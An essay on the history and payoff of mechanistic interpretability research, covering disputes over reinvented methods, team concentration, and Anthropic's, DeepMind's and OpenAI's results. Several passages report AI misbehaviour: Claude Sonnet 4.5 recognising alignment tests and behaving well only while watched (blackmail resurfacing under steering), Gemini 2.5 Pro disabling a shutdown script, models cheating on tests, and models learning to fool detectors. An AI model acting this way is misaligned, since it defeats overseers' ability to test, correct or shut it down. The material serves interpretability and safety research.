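In 2023 Casper argued that safety researchers had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of existing interpretability work. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. He added that some of them rather dismissively called everything else in the field "traditional interpretability".

Superposition was one of his main examples. Machine-learning researchers had studied overlapping representations under the name "entanglement" since 2012, and a 2016 paper on words with several meanings had used the term "superposition". Casper thought the early Circuits work had engaged too little with these studies, although he acknowledged that the researchers later discussed them more thoroughly. He also noted that AlexNet, an influential image model from 2012, made neurons compete with each other, as Anthropic's new activation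 function did ten years later.

These examples show that other people had worked on the same problems under different names, so a newcomer who read only the safety teams' papers could easily have missed decades of relevant research. The examples don't show that anyone had already run Anthropic's experiments, and the toy models in particular clearly showed when superposition appears.

Casper called causal scrubbing, Redwood's method for testing explanations, an exciting approach. One of his readers suggested that Redwood might have duplicated Geiger's work.

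Both methods represent an explanation as a set of connected steps, match the steps to parts of the network, and replace activations with ones from other real inputs. Both then test only the final output, so an explanation can pass even if it includes a step the network doesn't perform, provided that step never affects the result.

Geiger's method and causal scrubbing differ in the swaps they make. Geiger's method includes swaps that should change the answer, such as the one that turns 6 into 12. Causal scrubbing allows only swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, which is why a vague hypothesis can pass easily. For example, it could replace the first sum from (1, 2, 3) with the one from (2, 1, 9), because both are 3, and the answer should still be 6.

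Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it can use a different replacement on each route by which an activation affects the output, and so mix more inputs at once. Early versions of Geiger's method changed only one step at a time. If a network computed the same thing several times and took a majority vote, a single change would not affect the output, and a wrong explanation could pass. Later versions allowed several changes together.

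The scores also differ. Geiger's group counted how often the network's answer exactly matched the program's, while Redwood compared average performance before and after the swaps, which allowed errors in opposite directions to cancel out. A detailed comparison of the methods, published after Casper's criticism, found that each accepted some hypotheses the other rejected. It still predicted similar results in practice, and one of its authors thought the choice of particular algorithms was largely a historical accident.

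The two groups had therefore arrived at much the same idea, but Redwood already knew of Geiger's work. In their introduction to causal scrubbing, Chan and colleagues discussed causal tracing, Anthropic's induction heads and unpublished ideas from the Alignment Research Center. They didn't mention Geiger, though they thanked Casper for his feedback. One of the team later replied that they had known Geiger's work well and considered it different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it. They hoped a forthcoming paper would correct this.

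That reply answers the charge of not reading but leaves the charge of insularity unanswered, because readers of Redwood's introduction had no way to find a closely related method or judge whether the differences mattered.

Other readers defended the practice itself. One thought it was valuable to reinvent and reframe old ideas. Another said "reinventing" was far too strong a word for circuits research, and pointed out that toy problems have often led scientists to theories that help with real ones. Casper agreed about toy problems but said that work on them should eventually produce competitive tools. He saw no clear trend in that direction after six years of circuits research.

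The two sides soon had more contact. In December 2023, Geiger presented *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* at an event held by FAR AI, a safety non-profit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) cites both Geiger's work and Redwood's, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) has a separate section on causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended the theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). The final version, published in a journal in 2025, includes causal scrubbing, causal tracing and sparse autoencoders among the methods the theory can describe.

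### How "mechanistic" came to mark a community

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" while working on image models. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were then the usual way to explain an image model and were much criticized. Circuits were a new approach in that field, but when Olah and his colleagues turned to language in 2021, researchers there already had similar aims and methods.

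The word has since acquired four meanings, which Saphra and Wiegreffe set out from the most technical to the most social:

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by people from the mechanistic community, which grew out of AI safety |
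| Broad cultural | Any interpretability research, especially on language models |

A study can be mechanistic in one sense and not in another. Sparse autoencoders find correlations, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) points out, so on their own they don't meet the narrow technical definition. ROME fits that definition better because it depends on interventions. Yet in a 2022 guide for newcomers, Neel Nanda classed ROME as something other than mechanistic. He did count activation patching as mechanistic, and credited it to Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that two groups, one of them Geiger's, had used activation patching on neural networks in 2020.

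They blame the split partly on where people published. Until mid-2023, the mechanistic interpretability community mostly shared its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Many academics didn't know about this work, and safety researchers may have mistaken the academics' absence for a lack of interest. When safety researchers began to publish at conferences, some academics complained publicly that the new papers ignored earlier work. One of these academics, Jacob Andreas, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

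Saphra and Wiegreffe largely agree with these complaints. Researchers in NLP had long debated whether probes revealed anything about a model, and in 2018 some found that a probe could appear to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained network. Safety researchers later had similar arguments about their own methods. But Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the work on induction heads a real advance, because it explained how two attention heads work together, while earlier studies had described heads one at a time.

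Saphra and Wiegreffe write their history from the academic side of the divide, and they sort papers partly by the authors' backgrounds and professional connections. But they discussed it with Olah and Nanda, and Nanda had already conceded that safety researchers were neglecting specialist NLP venues. The ACL's restrictions on posting papers before review, which it later removed, had put some people off. By 2024 many academics had begun to call their own work mechanistic too. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that one reason was that students and funders were looking for mechanistic interpretability.

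### Concentration or dispersion?

The best argument for concentrating the work is that a small group of people who know each other can move quickly. Anthropic's researchers did this by sharing tools among themselves and early drafts with other groups. Researchers at different universities can also share drafts and tools, but they have to do much more of the organising themselves.

A company can also pay for a project from its own budget, whereas Meng, Bau and Belinkov relied on an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy, the Israel Science Foundation, two fellowships, and two programmes run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Some of this money was for AI safety, so the camps were already less clearly separated in funding than in publishing. Interpretability could also spread to many institutions while still depending on a few donors.

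A more dispersed field is better able to catch mistakes. For example, outside researchers found the errors in OpenAI's explanations of neurons. People trained in different subjects also bring different tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe list linguistics and automata theory (the mathematical study of simple abstract machines) as academic interests that were still uncommon in the mechanistic community. RASP, the language that DeepMind's Tracr compiles into transformers, came out of that kind of academic work.

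Universities also train people who may later work anywhere. A company may train its recruits very well, but mainly to do its own research. The safety community had to build its own training programs, such as MATS, which has become a major way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning.

Another risk of depending on the safety community, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, is that its members might lose faith in interpretability and take their money elsewhere. Redwood's researchers had already done so by 2023. Academics who study language models out of curiosity would be more likely to carry on.

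Much of the benefit of concentrating researchers in one team came from reading each other's drafts and using the same tools, which researchers with different employers can also do. The stronger argument for company teams is that they had more money and access to the largest models. ROME shows how much a university group could do without either, at least on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Who was doing the work by 2025

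The 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues gives a rough picture of how the mechanistic branch had changed. Its 29 authors had the following affiliations:

| Main affiliation | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 9 | 31% |
| Apollo Research | 6 | 21% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 7% |
| Other companies, non-profits and research groups | 9 | 31% |

The 2025 paper's authors came from 19 institutions, compared with the five in Conjecture's summary. Only two of those five, Anthropic and DeepMind, are among the 19. Bau, Geiger, Geva and Casper are all co-authors, so by then people from both sides of the earlier dispute were writing together.

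The old teams remained influential after they ended. At least nine of the 29 had earlier contributed to interpretability research at one of the five organisations, including McGrath, who had moved from DeepMind to Goodfire. Some of the apparent dispersion therefore comes from people moving from a few organisations to many.

This sample is small and not random. Apollo Research put the review together on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, which probably explains why Apollo has more authors than any other institution. Excluding Apollo's authors, universities account for 39 per cent of the list and the two frontier developers for 22 per cent. Counting authors also doesn't measure how much each institution spends or publishes. OpenAI doesn't appear on the list, though it had an interpretability team.

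Attendance at recent workshops confirms that interest has grown, but the figures don't show whether it has spread to more institutions because they don't include where attendees worked. A yearly count of affiliations on every paper at BlackboxNLP and the mechanistic interpretability workshops would measure concentration much better, though it would also need to include papers on companies' own websites.

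## Did permanent teams pay off?

The teams of 2021 and 2022 had different goals, so it is fairest to judge each by its own. Anthropic told investors in 2022 that it needed tools to look inside its models and confirm that their safeguards worked. DeepMind wanted similar tools, and by April 2024 the main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them. OpenAI had promised little, and admitted in 2022 that it was underinvested in interpretability.

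A team's survival is the easiest result to check, but it is weak evidence that the research was worthwhile. Redwood gave up interpretability in 2023. Most of Conjecture's interpretability researchers had left by that autumn, less than a year after they published the report on sparse autoencoders that others built on. Anthropic and Google DeepMind still had teams in July 2026, and OpenAI had one in December 2025, but all three are frontier developers that could afford to keep a team through a bad year. Discoveries about how models work and help checking them before release are better evidence of a team's success.

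### Anthropic's discoveries

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders on a small language model to separate the overlapping features that had made layers of neurons so hard to read. The following year, the team extracted features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Until then, it was unclear whether the method would work on a model that size.

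In 2025 the team moved from features to circuits. Using circuit tracing, the method behind its attribution graphs, researchers found that models plan ahead for words they have not yet reached. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI and wants to understand networks completely, describes circuit tracing in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as giving up some rigour to work on frontier models.

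Some of Anthropic's earlier findings had also proved useful, though not always for safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field on a Stanford website, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That is a scientific payoff, but it is also the kind of result Conjecture had warned about in 2022, because it helps people build more capable models.

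### Auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's clearest practical success came when its safety tests stopped working. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its usual alignment tests on the model and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

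Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which had five people, dealt with this by steering, a technique that changes a model's activations as it runs. They took one prompt that suggested a test and another that suggested a real user, and subtracted the activations:

v = activation on the test prompt − activation on the real-user prompt

They then removed this direction while the model took the alignment tests:

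new activation = old activation − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. Suppose the two prompts produce activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), so v is (2, 0). If the activation during an alignment test is (2.5, 4) and α is 1, steering changes it to (0.5, 4). This lowers only the first number, which carried the hint of a test.

With steering, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers used the model's internals to correct a misleading safety test, which is close to what Anthropic had told investors it wanted. Google DeepMind's account is second-hand, though Lindsey commented on a draft. Nothing in it suggests that the finding changed Anthropic's decision to release the model.

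The 8 per cent is also hard to interpret. The vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind thought this unlikely. Still, several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without causing it to blackmail anyone, so the result depended on which vector the researchers chose.

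The success owed little to the field's most expensive research. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts, and nobody had to explain how the model recognised a test. In a talk that month, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the long effort to understand models almost completely had been basically useless, whereas a simple subtraction had worked.

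### Words a model hasn't said

Anthropic's July 2026 paper took a more ambitious approach. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) used a method called the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model could put into words if asked, even if it never mentioned them.

For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's output, now or later in the text, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. Suppose a change in one direction raises the score of "orange" by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4 in three prompts. The average is 0.4, so this direction generally makes the model readier to say "orange". If the effects were 0.9, −0.9 and 0, the average would be 0, because the effect depends entirely on the context. Leaving out some rescaling, the lens reads an activation h as

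word scores = W J h

J is the table of average effects for that layer, and W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation tends to make the model say.

In one test, the team told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting. "Orange" ranked first in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, "nine" appeared in the later layers and "seven" in layers after that.

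Only about 25 of these word directions were active at a time, and together they accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. To test whether this small part mattered more than the rest, the team prompted the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the representation of its choice for that of another item. They split each concept's representation into the part the lens could read and the remainder, and changed both parts by the same amount.

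| What the researchers swapped | How often the new item was among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 88% |
| The part of each concept that the lens could read | 59% |
| The remainder of each concept | 5% |

The readable part typically accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of a concept's variation but nearly all of the effect. The 5 per cent attributed to the remainder disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part in later layers.

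The 88 per cent figure is not very surprising, because the team had chosen those directions for their effect on the model's words. The results on reasoning are more informative. When the team suppressed the readable part, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, the researchers changed "Spanish" to "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage. The model then named the wrong language when asked, but kept writing in Spanish.

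The lens also revealed signs of problems. When the model read fabricated search results, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "injection". In a model trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The researchers had planted the problem in both cases, so these examples don't show how often the lens would reveal a fault that nobody suspected.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only part of what the model does. It finds only concepts that match a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the model's layers. Most of the model's processing also happens outside the part the method can read.

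Anthropic published invited experts' comments on its study as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, pointed to an earlier Anthropic finding that a model's description of how it added two numbers has little to do with the actual calculation. An auditor who reads only what a model could report might therefore miss how it reached its answer.

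Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. He was convinced that models have a kind of working memory and that the lens can partly read it, though he doubted some of the details. He planned to try the lens in audits of Google's Gemini models, but expected it to miss important things and raise many false alarms. He said he wouldn't be surprised if it failed to help with any given investigation. By 2026 Anthropic therefore had tools that could help with an audit but could not confirm that a model was safe.

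### Sparse autoencoders against a simple probe

Google DeepMind got disappointing results when it tested whether its main method, sparse autoencoders, could beat simpler ones at something people actually needed. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained that they ran the test because they had invested heavily in the method without knowing how well it worked.

The task was to tell from a model's activations whether a user meant to do harm. The model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. The team collected harmful and harmless requests, and disguised some of the harmful ones with jailbreaks, text that tricks a model into answering. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests by asking, for example, how many words it contained. They trained on 4,046 prompts and held back another 3,850 from different sources, with different jailbreaks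 and disguises.

One kind of detector was a linear probe trained on all the activations in a layer, and the other used only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. The team expected the second kind to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

Each detector's score was how often it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. If a detector gave two harmful prompts 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones 0.7 and 0.2, it would rank three of the four harmful-harmless pairs correctly and score 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.5.

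The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and over 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit the training data. Detectors using more features, up to 50, were almost perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

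The researchers also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It scored only about 0.002 lower than the original probe on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstruction had apparently lost some useful information.

Smith and colleagues acknowledged that a single task can't settle how useful a method is. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have struggled. The comparison was also slightly unfair. A feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, and the correction probably helped the linear probe too.

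Other studies supported the result. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on many more datasets and found that sparse autoencoders rarely performed best. Simpler methods also found faults in data about as well. Other researchers reported poor results when they used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial data with known features, as Conjecture had in 2022, but its autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of those features.

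However, researchers at Anthropic found that sparse autoencoders had a slight advantage in detecting requests to misuse biology. Nanda also thought they were very good at suggesting explanations nobody had considered, and that they did worse than simpler methods mainly when a researcher already knew which concept to look for. This role is useful, but much smaller than researchers had hoped.

### Why DeepMind changed its aims

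The March 2025 results led Google DeepMind's team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. That July, according to Wiblin, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models fully. He thought that detecting 90 per cent of the concepts a model was using, 90 per cent of the time, would help enough if developers combined interpretability with other methods. In December the team announced that it had moved from "ambitious" to "pragmatic" interpretability.

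One of the team's reasons was that models had changed. They now showed behaviour worth investigating directly, such as cheating in tests and appearing to resist being shut down, and many existing methods were hard to apply to them because they reason at length and use other software as they work. The other reason was disappointment with what ambitious research had achieved, including the team's own. Autoencoders still failed to reconstruct part of their input, and networks often compensated when a researcher removed a component, much as Wang and colleagues had found with GPT-2's backup heads.

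Google DeepMind's team also criticized how it had spent 2024. It had worked on making autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. This gave the team a score to improve, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for the method to be useful. The team now advises researchers to choose a goal that matters for safety, find a task on current models that tracks progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

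One example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never had to examine its activations. The explanation may not apply to every model, since outside researchers found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions.

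Google's team denied that the company wanted its researchers to produce something useful sooner, and said they had a lot of freedom. It also pointed out that people outside the big companies, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Stephen Casper, had argued for much the same approach. Redwood had reached a similar view of its own work two years earlier.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

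Gao's essay, published within days of the DeepMind announcement, defended the original goal of full understanding. He compared pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger, which can show a programmer that several assumptions are wrong at once. He also expected future AI to be very different from current models, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

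Gao's main evidence was OpenAI's 2025 work on sparse circuits. His team trained models from scratch with relatively few connections between their parts, so that each task would involve only a small piece of the network. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, 1,664 channels in all, and left out the layers of neurons. In the new models, OpenAI could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

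OpenAI also used a slightly stricter test. Wang and colleagues had replaced everything outside their circuit with its average over similar sentences. OpenAI averaged over all kinds of training text instead, which makes it harder for information about the task to leak in from outside the circuit.

This was a big improvement, but OpenAI had designed the models to be easy to explain, while Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 without modifying it. Gao admitted that this made the comparison difficult, and that neurons outside the chosen circuits were much harder to interpret. He didn't expect the method to work on frontier models, but he hoped that researchers would learn how to interpret GPT-2 by studying a fully understood copy of GPT-1, the first model in the series.

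Gao also disputed the idea that progress in ambitious research can't be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or apply causal scrubbing, and measure how much performance falls. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest of these tests. Gao took this to mean that the field had plenty of room to improve, but someone deciding which research to fund could easily draw the opposite conclusion.

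One reader doubted that the goal was possible, because being certain of even one answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that might make the answer wrong. If Gao would settle for a reasonably reliable answer, the reader couldn't see how his approach differed from the pragmatic one.

Another reader gave a better reason to keep pursuing full understanding, which is that a model trained against a partial detector may learn to fool it. Full understanding would let developers find and fix the cause of the problem, and might be harder to evade. Steering and probes have this weakness, but nobody has shown that full understanding would avoid it.

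On the Alignment Forum, some readers of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to planning research around its likely benefits. One pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic, who had deliberately left interpretability out of a list of safety problems in 2021, thought the field's disappointment had been entirely foreseeable and blamed it partly on excessive deference to Olah.

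*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, published later that December, proposed a third approach, which was to train AI systems to do the interpreting. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder uses only that list to answer questions about what the model will do. People can check the answers against the model's behaviour. The encoder might develop a much more complete understanding than any person could, but people would see only the concepts on the list.

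The two main camps partly agreed. Google DeepMind still wanted some people to attempt full reverse-engineering, and Gao valued open-ended exploration as well as measurable results. They disagreed mostly about what the next researcher should work on. Someone who expects dangerous AI that resembles current models within a few years has good reason to choose the pragmatic approach. Gao's case is stronger if there is more time or if AI changes a great deal.

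Gao stressed that he wasn't speaking for all of OpenAI's interpretability team, but at least some of its members were pursuing the more ambitious goal.

### DeepMind's priorities in July 2026

*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes what Nanda's team did after the change. The team worked on probes and helped Google use them in Gemini to detect misuse. It also investigated suspicious behaviour to find out whether a model had bad intentions or had misunderstood its instructions. It built AI agents that quickly show how a change in training has affected a model, and other safety researchers at the company were already using them.

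The team had not completely abandoned its earlier methods. It released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for outside researchers studying Google's open models. It was also preparing for models that might stop reasoning in readable text, which would rule out the simple method that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

By this account, the team became more useful after it gave up the aims it had stated in 2024. It had achieved the first, scaling up sparse autoencoders, but found that this mattered less than it had hoped. The probes that went into Gemini are a much older idea, and DeepMind had used similar ones to study AlphaZero in 2021. Shah and Farquhar lead the company's safety work and were reporting on their own group. They don't say how many cases of misuse the probes caught.

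### Would short projects have done as well?

Some of the best evidence against sparse autoencoders came from a short project. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explains that Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels did the study in a group that Nanda mentored through MATS. In another MATS project, which Nanda's team supervised, researchers found features that seemed to show whether a model knew anything about a person or thing. Changing these features could make the model invent facts or refuse to answer easy questions. Lindsey, at Anthropic, supervised a project in which researchers explored for a month or two before finding a direction linked to a model's role as an assistant.

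These projects show that a few people can make important discoveries in a few months. They don't show that the field could do without permanent teams, since people from those teams chose or supervised the work. Google DeepMind's wider safety group advised more than 70 outside pieces of work in two years. Someone at a university could have supervised the projects instead, and Max Tegmark of MIT co-authored Kantamneni's paper. But a mentor who follows the subject for years probably helps newcomers choose better projects.

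Universities could also have developed some of the methods. Nanda found that the Jacobian lens worked well with just ten short prompts, so it doesn't require a company's budget, and steering needs even fewer resources. But a university could not have tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release or added probes to Gemini without access from the companies, which they could in principle have given to visiting researchers.

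The Sonnet audit suggests a better argument for permanence. Anthropic discovered shortly before a release that its tests were no longer working, and it already had people who knew how to change a model's activations. Recruiting a temporary team in time would have been hard. A standing team may therefore be valuable partly because it is available when something goes wrong, which a list of publications won't show.

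One way to measure the difference is to record how long outsiders take to reach the same results independently. Suppose a company team makes ten discoveries and keeps them private for a year, and outside groups make seven of the same discoveries within six months. The team's contribution would be the other three, plus a head start of up to six months on the seven. Companies would have to privately register each finding when they made it, or nobody could tell who was first. The outside groups would also need mentors with no connection to the company.

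A more direct experiment would keep access and money the same and vary only how long people stay. A company could split a budget evenly between a standing team and a series of six-month groups, give them all the same unreleased models, and ask them to find faults that other staff had hidden. If the short-term groups found as many faults, the case for permanent teams would be much weaker. The experiment should run for several years, because a standing team's advantage may grow as its members build tools and learn from their mistakes. It should also include some urgent problems at short notice, where experience should help most.
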